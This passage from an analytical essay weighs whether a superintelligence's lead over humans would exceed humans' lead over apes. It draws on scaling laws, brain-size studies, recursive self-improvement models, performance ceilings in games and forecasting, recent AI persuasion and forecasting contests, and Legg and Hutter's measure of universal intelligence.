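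The results for chess and Go are in Elo ratings, which reflect how often a player beats others. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 means a hundred to one, so when Elo rises steadily, the odds of winning grow exponentially. In 2021 the researcher Andy Jones trained programs to play the board game Hex and found that, until they played perfectly, each tenfold increase in computing added about 500 points, which multiplies the odds of winning by about 18. The experiment therefore shows diminishing returns in Elo but more than proportional returns in odds, and neither is obviously the right measure of ability.

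Developers of language models track loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute lowered it by about 11 percent. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a more detailed scaling law in 2022:

loss = 1.69 + 406/*N*⁰·³⁴ + 411/*D*⁰·²⁸

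*N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable strengths of the model's connections, and *D* is the amount of training text. The 1.69 is a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly. If developers balance *N* and *D* well, ten times the compute removes about 30 percent of the loss above the floor. Repeated tenfold increases would cut an excess of 100 units to about 70, then 49, then 35. Each increase gains less than the last, so by this measure returns are worse than logarithmic.

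But loss is a poor measure of ability. A model can greatly lower its loss by learning grammar and common phrases. Predicting the last line of a mathematical proof may require much more intelligence but barely lower the average loss. The small reductions as loss nears its minimum could therefore reflect the largest gains in ability.

Models also do better when they spend more computing on each question. OpenAI reported in September 2024 that its model o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on a hard American school mathematics exam with one attempt at each problem. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised this to 83 percent, and using a scoring program to choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93 percent. The first gain of nine points took 64 times as much computing, and the next ten points took about 16 times as much again and a better way of choosing answers.

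Broader indices combine many tests, and their yearly gains can be converted into gains per tenfold increase in effective compute. Suppose an index rises 10 points a year. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Genewein and colleagues assume, effective compute grows about elevenfold a year and the index gains 9.5 points per tenfold increase. They also cite an estimate of sixfold yearly improvement in algorithms, which would reduce the gain to 7.4 points.

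If returns are logarithmic and effective compute grows at a steady rate, ability should rise in a straight line over time. Genewein and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report, which found that performance on many tests had recently been improving faster, so returns may have been better than logarithmic. The design of the tests could also explain part of the faster improvement, because a score often rises slowly while nearly every question is too hard, quickly once many are within reach, and slowly again near the top.

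### Brain size and test scores among people

People with larger brains do slightly better on intelligence tests. In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies of more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24, so differences in brain volume account for about 6 percent of the variation in scores. They also found signs that researchers had published strong correlations more readily than weak ones.

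The correlation doesn't prove that a larger brain makes someone more intelligent, because good childhood nutrition, for instance, could improve both. James Lee and colleagues tested this in 2019 by comparing siblings, who usually grow up in the same home. In a sample of about 1,000 people, the sibling with the larger brain still tended to score higher on intelligence tests, with a correlation of 0.18 after correcting for measurement error. Differences between families therefore probably don't explain the whole effect. But men's brains are on average about 10 percent larger than women's, with little or no difference in average test scores, so the way a brain is organised can evidently make up for its smaller size.

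We can use the larger correlation to estimate how many IQ points a tripling of brain volume would add. Brain volume varies among people with a standard deviation of roughly 10 percent, so a brain 10 percent larger goes with about 3.6 extra IQ points. A tripling equals between 11 and 12 such increases, so if returns are logarithmic, it would add about 41 points. A person with a brain the size of a chimpanzee's would then have an IQ of about 59.

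People with an IQ of 59 generally learn to talk and can master many skills that no chimpanzee has. So if this very long extrapolation is even roughly right, the difference in brain size explains only part of the human–ape gap.

### How many human–ape gaps would fit

Suppose for now that brain size explains the whole gap between humans and apes, so that the gap is one tripling, or 0.48 orders of magnitude. Dividing the available growth in effective compute, also in orders of magnitude, by 0.48 gives the number of further gaps of the same size.

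Davidson and colleagues first estimated that better software alone could add about 13 orders of magnitude, and later lowered this to 12, which would be about 25 human–ape gaps. Twelve is also the smallest total that remains if Cannell is right about both chips and software. The count of 25 applies if we start with a machine that matches a person but needed far more computing to train. If we count only software that learns more efficiently than the brain, the estimate is 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, or about 8 to 21 gaps.

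Logarithmic returns therefore make the superintelligence gap small only if growth in effective compute stops early. At tenfold growth a year, effective compute triples about every six months, so growth would have to stop within about six months of machines matching humans to keep the gap smaller than one human–ape gap. Even if companies bought no more chips and chips never improved, algorithms that became three times as efficient each year would add one such gap a year.

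All this assumes that developers use the growth for one better system, not for more copies.

### Problems with the example

Human brains differ from chimpanzee brains in wiring as well as size, and humans spend longer growing up and learning. If these differences count as extra effective compute, the human–ape gap is much more than a factor of three, and fewer gaps of that size fit into the same growth. The table shows how the answer changes, though its multiples for learning and wiring are illustrative because nobody has measured them.

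| What separates humans from chimpanzees | Total factor | Gaps in 4 orders of magnitude | Gaps in 10 | Gaps in 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size only | 3 | 8.4 | 21 | 25 |
| Size, and twice as much learning | 6 | 5.1 | 13 | 15 |
| The same, with wiring 100 times as effective | 600 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| The same, with wiring 10,000 times as effective | 60,000 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 |

Even in the last row, the superintelligence gap is at least about as large as the human–ape gap. But if human wiring provides something that no amount of extra computing could give a chimpanzee, as Deutsch believes, we can't express the human–ape gap as a factor.

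The history of computers is another reason to doubt that each tripling is worth a human–ape gap. Thorstad notes that the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, which is 33 million times as many, or almost 16 triplings. Few people would say that each tripling left computers as far above their predecessors as humans are above chimpanzees. What computers could do also depended on their programs, most of which weren't designed to become more intelligent on a larger chip. But a brain might likewise gain little from three times as many neurons unless its organisation also changed.

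Equal steps in ability may also have very unequal consequences. Suppose a task has 100 stages and one mistake ruins it. A system with a 1 percent chance of a mistake at each stage finishes the task 37 percent of the time. Cutting that chance to 0.1 percent raises the success rate to 90 percent. Another tenfold cut, an equal step on a logarithmic scale, raises it only to 99 percent. The step from ape to human might likewise have reached a point where a little more ability made science and technology possible.

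Finally, ability may grow more slowly as compute increases. Genewein and colleagues say that scaling laws have predicted improvements well over a limited range, but that they eventually level off and simple versions sometimes fail. Nobody has tested a scaling law across another 12 orders of magnitude. If gains in ability shrank by 30 percent with every tenfold increase in compute, as the excess loss does in the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues, all future gains would add up to only about 3.3 times the gain from the first tenfold increase. If the first tripling of compute produced a gain equal to the human–ape gap, the total would be about six or seven such gaps, however much compute developers used.

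### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

Chalmers expects a very large gap to open because each machine could design a better one. His argument assumes that the returns to design don't diminish. His proportionality thesis is that when designers become more intelligent, the machines they can design become more intelligent by at least the same proportion. If every generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the forty-ninth generation is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first designer.

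Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to this process. A gain of 10 percent might lead to a gain of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on. In that case no later machine would ever be more than about 21 percent above the starting point. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* makes the same point, that a system could improve itself infinitely many times without passing a fixed level. It also quotes Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who thought a "complexity brake" slows research into intelligence because the subject becomes harder as researchers learn more.

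Diminishing returns don't always impose a limit, though. If successive generations gained 10 percent, then a half, a third, a quarter of that and so on, intelligence would grow without bound, but it would take about 600 generations to double.

Chalmers defends proportionality by suggesting that a 10 percent gain would probably bring breakthroughs that lead to an even larger gain. His example is Alan Turing, whose modest advantage over other people as a designer helped produce the computer. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. He also doubts that Turing's advantage as a designer was modest, or that it came from greater intelligence, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent and designed nothing comparable. These objections seem right. Turing's success shows that returns can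 be high at one moment, but it gives little reason to expect them to stay high for 49 generations.

Whether the thesis is true also depends on how we measure intelligence. Suppose successive machines score 1, 2, 4 and 8, each doubling the last. On a logarithmic scale, the same machines could score 1, 2, 3 and 4, with gains of 100, 50 and 33 percent. Chalmers accepts that rescaling can make his argument fail, but answers that only measures that fit our ordinary judgments of intelligence should count. We can use those judgments to rank a human above a mouse, but it is much less clear that we can use them to choose between a scale and its logarithm.

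Chalmers also shows that the argument does not require general intelligence. Machines might improve at programming, for example, and use that ability to build still better programmers. Their other abilities would then improve only as far as they depend on programming. Such machines could be far better than people at writing software but have a much smaller lead in diplomacy. A superintelligence has to excel at virtually everything, so its lead over humans would vary greatly between tasks.

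### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks that such extraordinary growth requires extraordinary evidence, and that the claim's defenders haven't provided it. He doesn't argue that such growth is physically impossible.

One danger is projecting a fast trend too far. World population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and under a famous 1960 model it would become infinite in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

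Research also tends to get harder as people make the easy discoveries. American regulators approved more than 40 drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems rather than the people working on them.

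Computer chips offer evidence for both sides. Progress became much more expensive, but the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years because companies greatly increased their research. Automated researchers could provide another large increase in research. Thorstad replies that even a small decline in productivity adds up over many rounds of self-improvement, and that spending on chips can't keep growing forever.

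Bottlenecks could slow the process too. If engineers make nine tenths of a program's work instantaneous but can't speed up the rest, the program runs only ten times as fast. New factories, power stations and mines also take time to build, however good the designs are. Thorstad adds that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

Most of these reasons concern how fast the gap would open. A 20-year bottleneck would delay a large gap by 20 years, but wouldn't make it smaller in the end. Physical limits restrict its final size, but the limits on today's transistors are much tighter than those on computation in general. Thorstad's point that exponential growth in computing brings linear gains also leaves room for a large gap, as the example of the 25 triplings shows.

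### How fast a gap would open

If returns diminish too quickly, a large gap might take so long to open that it would never matter. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a standard economic model for estimating this:

yearly growth rate of *A* = *θ* × *I*^*λ* ÷ *A*^*β*

*A* is the efficiency of software, *I* is the amount of research, and *θ* sets the overall pace. The exponent *λ* determines how much extra progress more research brings, and *β* determines how quickly further improvements become harder. The ratio *r* = *λ*/*β* measures the returns to research.

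Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *I* grows in step with *A*. Growth accelerates if *r* is above 1, because the extra researchers more than make up for the harder problems, and slows if *r* is below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year and that *λ* is 1.

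| Returns to research, *r* | Each doubling takes | Time to gain 4 orders of magnitude | Time to gain 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long as the last | 3.4 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 | As long as the last | 13 years | 40 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long as the last | 48 years | About 5,300 years |

In the top row, growth accelerates until the last eight orders of magnitude take only about two weeks. Real systems would hit other limits before then. In the bottom row, the model sets no upper limit on software, but nobody alive today would see most of the growth. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* concludes that returns may be high enough for growth to accelerate, though the evidence is inconclusive.

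The table also leaves out growth in the number of chips, which would speed up all three cases. But *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that researchers need computing power for experiments and data for training, so a shortage of either could slow progress even with plenty of automated researchers.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar ratio, the strength of the feedback from AI to AI research divided by the rate at which research becomes harder. When the ratio is below 1, the effect of each improvement fades over successive rounds. The ratio can rise above 1 and later fall back, so a period of self-amplifying progress can end before machines reach any physical limit. If companies share their improvements, the industry as a whole might rise above 1 even if no company could do so alone.

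*Rebooting the Singularity*, by Davidson and a co-author, answers Thorstad and other critics by distinguishing a weak and a strong version of the claim that progress will become very rapid once AI can contribute to AI research. It argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and almost as worrying for AI safety, and it offers evidence that machine learning could meet the strong version's demands on growth. The argument for the weak version largely avoids Thorstad's objection, because he attacks sustained growth over many orders of magnitude, and a gap need not be that large to be dangerous. For the same reason, it gives little support to the claim that the gap would be enormous.

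Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that an intelligence explosion would probably stop accelerating once developers could no longer shorten the time between AI generations. Growth could still continue at a steady rate. If each generation took a month and doubled effective compute, effective compute would grow 4,096-fold in a year, or more than seven triplings.

The feedback loop might also produce many more researchers without producing much better ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates efficiency (how much research AI does with a given amount of computing) from capability (the share of research tasks it can do at all). Models that treat the two as interchangeable imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. The paper describes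 this as implausible. If the paper is right, a millionfold gain in efficiency could let a company run a million times as many AI systems at the level of those students without making any of them able to do Radford's job.

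## The claim that many tasks have a performance ceiling close to human level

A superintelligence could play noughts and crosses no better than a careful child. The game has fewer than 6,000 possible positions, and a child can learn to play it perfectly, which means never losing, so two perfect players always draw. The child is still far ahead of a chimpanzee, which doesn't understand the rules.

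If many important tasks have performance ceilings and the best people are already close to them, a superintelligence might have a far better mind than ours but get only slightly better results.

### Checkers

In 2007, after 18 years of work, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta proved that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, too many to examine individually. The team worked backwards from the end of the game and computed the result of perfect play for all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. They then searched forwards from the start until every line of play needed for the proof reached a position they had already solved.

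The best human player, Marion Tinsley, had come close to this ceiling without a computer. He lost fewer than ten serious games in more than four decades. In 1992 he beat Schaeffer's program, Chinook, by four wins to two, with 33 draws. Against a perfect opponent he would presumably have drawn most of his games.

### Vinding's calculation for chess

Nobody has solved chess, which has more than 10⁴⁰ possible positions, so estimates of its ceiling rely on Elo ratings. If a player's opponent has a rating *D* points higher, the player can expect to score:

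expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A player rated 700 points below their opponent can expect about 1.7 percent of the maximum score.

Vinding uses chess ratings to argue that the human range is wide and that there is little room above it. He puts a beginner at about 300. The highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, and Vinding cites estimates that the best possible machine would be rated around 3,600. Carlsen's peak is therefore about 2,600 points above the beginner and only about 700 below the best possible machine. If all humans were bunched together far below the best possible mind, we would expect the first gap to be smaller than the second.

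Measuring from a beginner makes the human range look wider than it should, because most of those 2,500 points come from practice. Vinding also gives a figure for trained players with the rank of "Expert", who are rated between 2,000 and 2,199, roughly 700 to 900 points below Carlsen. By that comparison, perfect play is about as far above the world's best player as he is above a strong amateur.

The ceiling of 3,600 is also doubtful. Recent versions of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, have ratings of about 3,600 or a little more from large volunteer-run tournaments between programs, and new versions still beat old ones. These ratings may not be on quite the same scale as Carlsen's, because programs hardly ever play rated games against people.

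Draws also make ratings at the top of the scale harder to interpret. If the stronger of two players never loses, winning half the games and drawing the rest puts it 191 points ahead under the formula. If it wins only one game in ten, its lead is 35 points, and if it wins one in fifty, 7 points. Most experts believe that chess, like checkers, is a draw with perfect play. As programs approach perfection, nearly all their games will therefore end in draws, and even a large improvement in how deeply a program analyzes a position will barely change its rating.

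Even if only results matter, perfect play doesn't necessarily set the ceiling, because it isn't always the best way to beat a weaker opponent. In a level position, a perfect player could choose any move that keeps the draw, including one that makes the draw easy for the opponent. A program that understood Carlsen's weaknesses could set traps for him instead and score better against him.

### Handicap stones in Go

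Go gives a second way to measure the distance to the top, because the weaker player can place extra stones on the board before the game. One amateur rank is worth about one stone, and by that count a complete beginner is nearly 40 stones below the best professionals. The best programs seem to be only two or three stones above those professionals. In 2018, Tencent's program Fine Art gave two stones to Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, and won.

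The room above the human champion in Go is even smaller than in chess when measured in stones, but it is large when measured in games won. DeepMind gave an Elo rating of 3,739 to the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. A year later it rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185. The difference of 1,446 points implies that the older program would win about one game in 4,000. Go shows this more clearly than chess because its games almost never end in a draw. White usually starts with some points to compensate for moving second, including a half point that prevents ties.

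A small head start can thus make up for a difference in skill that would otherwise decide almost every game. The evidence from Go supports Vinding if we measure how much better the moves could be, but not how often the better player wins.

### Chance and chaos

Outside games, some outcomes are hard to predict however clever the forecaster is. In a chaotic system such as the atmosphere, small errors in measuring the present grow until they ruin the forecast. If errors double at regular intervals, the forecast stays useful for:

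useful period = doubling time × log₂(largest tolerable error ÷ initial error)

If errors double every two days and a forecaster can tolerate an error 1,000 times the initial one, the forecast lasts about 20 days. Measurements 1,000 times as accurate would add only another 20 days.

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the real atmosphere is harder to predict than this, because errors in small features such as clouds grow faster than errors in large ones. Meteorologists have usually put the limit for forecasting a given day's weather at about two weeks. Today's forecasts are useful for roughly ten days, so a superintelligence could extend that range by less than half.

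But that limit may not be firm. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim used GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, to search for starting conditions that would have led to better forecasts. With the best of these, its forecasts remained useful for more than 30 days. They could find those conditions only by using the weather that followed, so nobody can yet make such forecasts in advance. If the result holds up, though, better knowledge of current conditions could improve forecasts more than meteorologists thought.

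Small events can also decide political outcomes. George W. Bush won the American presidency in 2000 because he carried Florida by 537 votes out of about six million. A year earlier, the best possible forecast might have been close to 50 percent for each candidate.

Chaos limits prediction more than it limits action. Someone who can't predict when a flood will come can still build a dam, and a superintelligence might be much better than people at preparing for events that neither could foresee.

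### Problems that take too long to compute

Some problems have answers that nobody can compute in a reasonable time. Deutsch's example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. It belongs to a large family of problems called NP-complete. Computer scientists know no method that solves every case of such a problem quickly, and most believe none exists, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, a superintelligence couldn't solve every case quickly either.

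This concerns only exact answers to the hardest cases, so it rules out less than it seems to. Many real cases are easier. In 2006 researchers found a trip through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no trip was shorter. Approximate answers can also be easier to find. In 1976 Nicos Christofides described a fast method that never gives a trip more than 50 percent longer than the shortest, as long as the distances behave like distances on a map. Later methods usually come within a few percent of the shortest.

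Both sides of the argument can point to good approximations. A machine can find excellent routes without solving the problem exactly, but people can find good ones too. In experiments with a few dozen points, people who draw a route by eye usually come within about 10 percent of the shortest, so even a perfect machine could shorten their routes by only about a tenth. With tens of thousands of points, people can't attempt the task without a computer.

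For other problems, an approximate answer is useless. Breaking one common kind of encryption, for example, requires finding the exact factors of a number more than 600 digits long. People can't do this with ordinary computers and known methods, and perhaps a superintelligence couldn't either. If so, both would fail, and there would be no gap between them on this task.

Nobody knows exactly where these limits lie. Many results rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the unproven assumption that, roughly, the time needed to solve certain problems must grow exponentially with their size. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of it. A correct refutation would mean some problems are easier than most experts thought, though they might still be far too hard to solve in practice.

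### Answers that only experiments can give

If two theories fit every observation so far equally well, even a superintelligence needs a new observation to choose between them, and some observations take a long time to make. A trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years. Peter Higgs and others predicted a new particle in 1964, but physicists confirmed it only in 2012, after building the Large Hadron Collider.

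A better mind could still learn much more from each experiment. Suppose there are 1,024 possible explanations and exactly one is true. A scientist who tests them one at a time will need about 500 tests on average. One who can design tests that each rule out half the remaining explanations will need only ten. If each test takes a year and the tests must be done one after another, the first scientist will need about 500 years and the second will need ten. The second could hardly go faster, though, because a test with two possible results can't do better than halve the list.

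The need for experiments therefore limits how quickly a superintelligence could make discoveries, but human scientists may be well below that limit. Genewein and colleagues caution that a superintelligence might not be able to cure ageing or build arbitrary objects with tiny robots.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI will far surpass people at relatively few real tasks. They think computers are so much better at chess because people are slow, and that speed makes little difference to most other work. They argue that human performance in many areas is already close to the limit set by "irreducible error", which is error due to chance.

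A common way of scoring forecasts shows what this means. The penalty for a forecast is the square of the difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the average penalty is:

average penalty = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance of happening. A perfect forecaster says 70 percent and has an average penalty of 0.21, while someone who says 60 percent has an average penalty of 0.22. The perfect forecaster is barely ahead because almost all of the other forecaster's penalty also comes from chance.

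But the size of the irreducible error depends on what the forecaster knows. A minister who has already decided to resign knows that the resignation is nearly certain, while the best outsider might say 30 percent. For a machine that noticed more in public records than people do, *p* would also be different. Human forecasters could therefore be close to the best accuracy possible given what they notice, but well short of what the records would allow.

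Narayanan and Kapoor make two specific predictions:

- AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools.
- AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

They consider the self-interest condition critical. They had already dismissed earlier tests that asked people only whether they believed something, or whether they would give a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate willingly. They also admit that their terms need to be more precise, since it isn't clear how much to allow for minor human failings such as impatience. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, says both predictions have already been falsified or soon will be.

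### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how persuasive AI systems and several groups of people were in almost 19,000 conversations. In three of the four experiments, British participants rated how far they agreed with a political position on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a persuader, without being told whether it was a person or a machine, and rated the position again. The researchers compared the results with those of people who had chatted about something unrelated, to account for changes that persuasion didn't cause.

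AI moved opinions by about 13 points. The best human group consisted of debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most of them returned after about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

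| Persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 (against AI in the same experiment) |

None of the 275 people in the first two experiments did better than the AI average. The AI's effect was about one and a half times that of the debaters, so the debaters were not close to the ceiling for this task.

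The AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. It answered almost at once with about 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, it matched the coached debaters. The tie could mean that both were close to the best anyone can do with so few words, or only that current models are about as skilled as good debaters. Either way, speed gave the AI a clear advantage in a task where Narayanan and Kapoor had said people are near the limit. The experiment may have exaggerated that advantage slightly, because people couldn't paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply.

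In the fourth experiment, which used real money, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI or with a fundraiser from a firm that had worked for the charity for years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence.

These results don't meet the exact terms of the prediction, because nobody in the study had to do anything clearly against their own interests. Changing an opinion in a survey requires no sacrifice, and giving away up to £1 is the kind of small voluntary donation that Narayanan and Kapoor had already excluded. But the results do count against the broader claim that trained people are already about as persuasive as anyone could be.

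The effects also faded. In a follow-up survey in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about politics, the AI's effect among respondents had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The researchers gave participants in the donation experiment a new bonus after about four and a half months and found no lasting effect from either kind of persuader. The ceiling on how much one short conversation can permanently change anyone may be low, even if the ceiling on its immediate effect is much higher.

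### AI against expert forecasters

On 5 September 2026 an AI became the first to win a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AIs came second and fifth. The questions covered many kinds of event, including whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres.

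The win doesn't meet the prediction's terms either. The Cup covers more than geopolitics, and it ranks entrants individually instead of setting AI against a team of trained people. Luck also affects who finishes first among hundreds of entrants. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such placings to exhibition results. Even so, the author thinks AI now forecasts nearly as well as skilled humans and can improve further, because some of its faults, such as failing to read certain web pages, should be easy to fix.

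A Metaculus contest in the first months of 2026 comes closer to the right comparison. It set a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the best AI systems on 99 questions, which also ranged well beyond geopolitics. Metaculus combined the forecasts within each team and scored the AI team against the professionals, with zero meaning that the teams were equally accurate. The AI team scored −1.25, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals were slightly ahead, but the difference could easily have been chance. Nine of the ten professionals also beat every individual AI system.

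The trend fits the prediction less well. *AI Forecasting in 2026* lists the AI team's scores in four earlier contests as −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.03, the last of them in the second quarter of 2025. AI therefore closed almost the whole gap within a year. If people are close to the ceiling, AI's scores should now level off near zero instead of continuing to rise.

The ForecastBench benchmark has produced similar results. It compares AI with superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), several systems are now statistically indistinguishable from them. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to estimate how they would do on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that every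 claim of parity therefore relies on the superforecasters' past performance, not on a current head-to-head comparison. The institute plans to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price works as a forecast. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined 527 forecasters on ForecastBench who had been given the market price. None had beaten it after he allowed for the number of tests. Market prices may already be close to the ceiling, or the test may have had too few questions to reveal a small advantage. The Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. This suggests that some prices leave plenty of room for improvement, though the most successful of many traders may just have been lucky.

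People may also keep an advantage on harder kinds of forecasting question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that AI now equals or beats the best people on ordinary questions. But experts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought it was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Governments need these forecasts when choosing between policies.

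### Small edges and open-ended work

Even a low ceiling might leave room for a superintelligence to win nearly every contest, because small advantages add up over many rounds. The tennis player Roger Federer won almost 80 percent of his singles matches but only 54 percent of his points. Someone with a 55 percent chance of winning each round will win most of 101 rounds about 84 percent of the time, and most of 1,001 rounds about 99.9 percent of the time. A company that traded shares with such an advantage could become very rich.

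A small advantage can matter when it is repeated over many contests, but it is still small. Humans' advantage over chimpanzees at arithmetic is far larger than winning 55 percent of the rounds. Repetition also helps only where contests are frequent, and a slightly better campaign strategist may take part in only a few close elections in a lifetime.

A stronger reply is that many important tasks have no known ceiling anywhere near human level. Genewein and colleagues cite a case in which AI found and checked nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Skilled programmers had worked on that code for decades and missed these flaws, so they can't have been close to the limit. The kernel has a finite number of flaws, but there is no obvious end to the theorems a mathematician could prove or the machines an engineer could design.

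Invention can also raise a ceiling that once looked fixed. An ordinary silicon solar cell can turn at most about 29 percent of sunlight into electricity, and the best ones already exceed 27 percent, so engineers who work only on those cells have little efficiency left to gain. But cells that stack several materials that each absorb a different part of the light have passed 47 percent under concentrated sunlight, and their theoretical limit is about 87 percent. A superintelligence that was no better than people at perfecting an existing design might still be much better at inventing new ones. But it would have to build and test each new device, so its lead over people would probably grow more slowly in engineering than in mathematics.

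## Whether both gaps can be measured on one scale

A superintelligence's lead over people would vary from task to task, as people's lead over chimpanzees does. Ranking the three would give their order but not the size of the gaps between them, so to say which lead is larger overall, we need a scale that covers all three and has units that mean the same thing at every point.

An ordinal scale only ranks things. The Mohs scale orders minerals by which can scratch which, with talc at 1, corundum at 9 and diamond at 10, although by other tests diamond is several times as hard as corundum. On an interval scale, equal differences in the numbers stand for equal differences in the thing measured. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as a rise from 70 to 80, and the two rises are still equal when converted to Fahrenheit.

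Suppose a test gives a chimpanzee 1 point, a human 10 and a machine 25.

| What we do with the scores | Chimpanzee | Human | Machine | Human's lead | Machine's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract them | 1 | 10 | 25 | 9 | 15 |
| Divide them | 1 | 10 | 25 | 10 times | 2.5 times |
| Add 100 to each, then divide | 101 | 110 | 125 | 1.09 times | 1.14 times |
| Keep the order but move the human to 20, then subtract | 1 | 20 | 25 | 19 | 5 |

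On the same test, a machine's lead over humans can be larger than humans' lead over apes if we subtract scores, but smaller if we divide them. If the test, like IQ, has no true zero, adding 100 to every score would be equally valid, and that can reverse the result we get by dividing. If the scores only rank the three, the human's score could be any number between the other two, so subtracting tells us nothing about the size of the gaps. Even if the scale had equal units and a true zero, we would still have to choose between subtracting and dividing.

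### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

One proposal for a common scale is in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. They define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one, but if the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

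An agent's score is its average reward over all such environments, with more weight on the simple ones:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- Υ(π) is the universal intelligence of the agent π.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect to earn in the environment μ.
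- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of μ. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment of 10 bits has a weight of about one thousandth and one of 30 bits about one billionth.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would get a very low score because it can only play chess. A simple program that records which actions led to rewards and usually repeats the best ones would score higher.

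AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had described earlier, has the highest possible score. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis and assigns higher probabilities to simpler ones. It updates these probabilities as it observes more, and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Other agents can beat it in particular environments, but none can beat its weighted average. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so nobody could build AIXI or calculate an agent's exact score. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) describes a practical substitute based on testing the agent in a large sample of simulated environments and combining the results.

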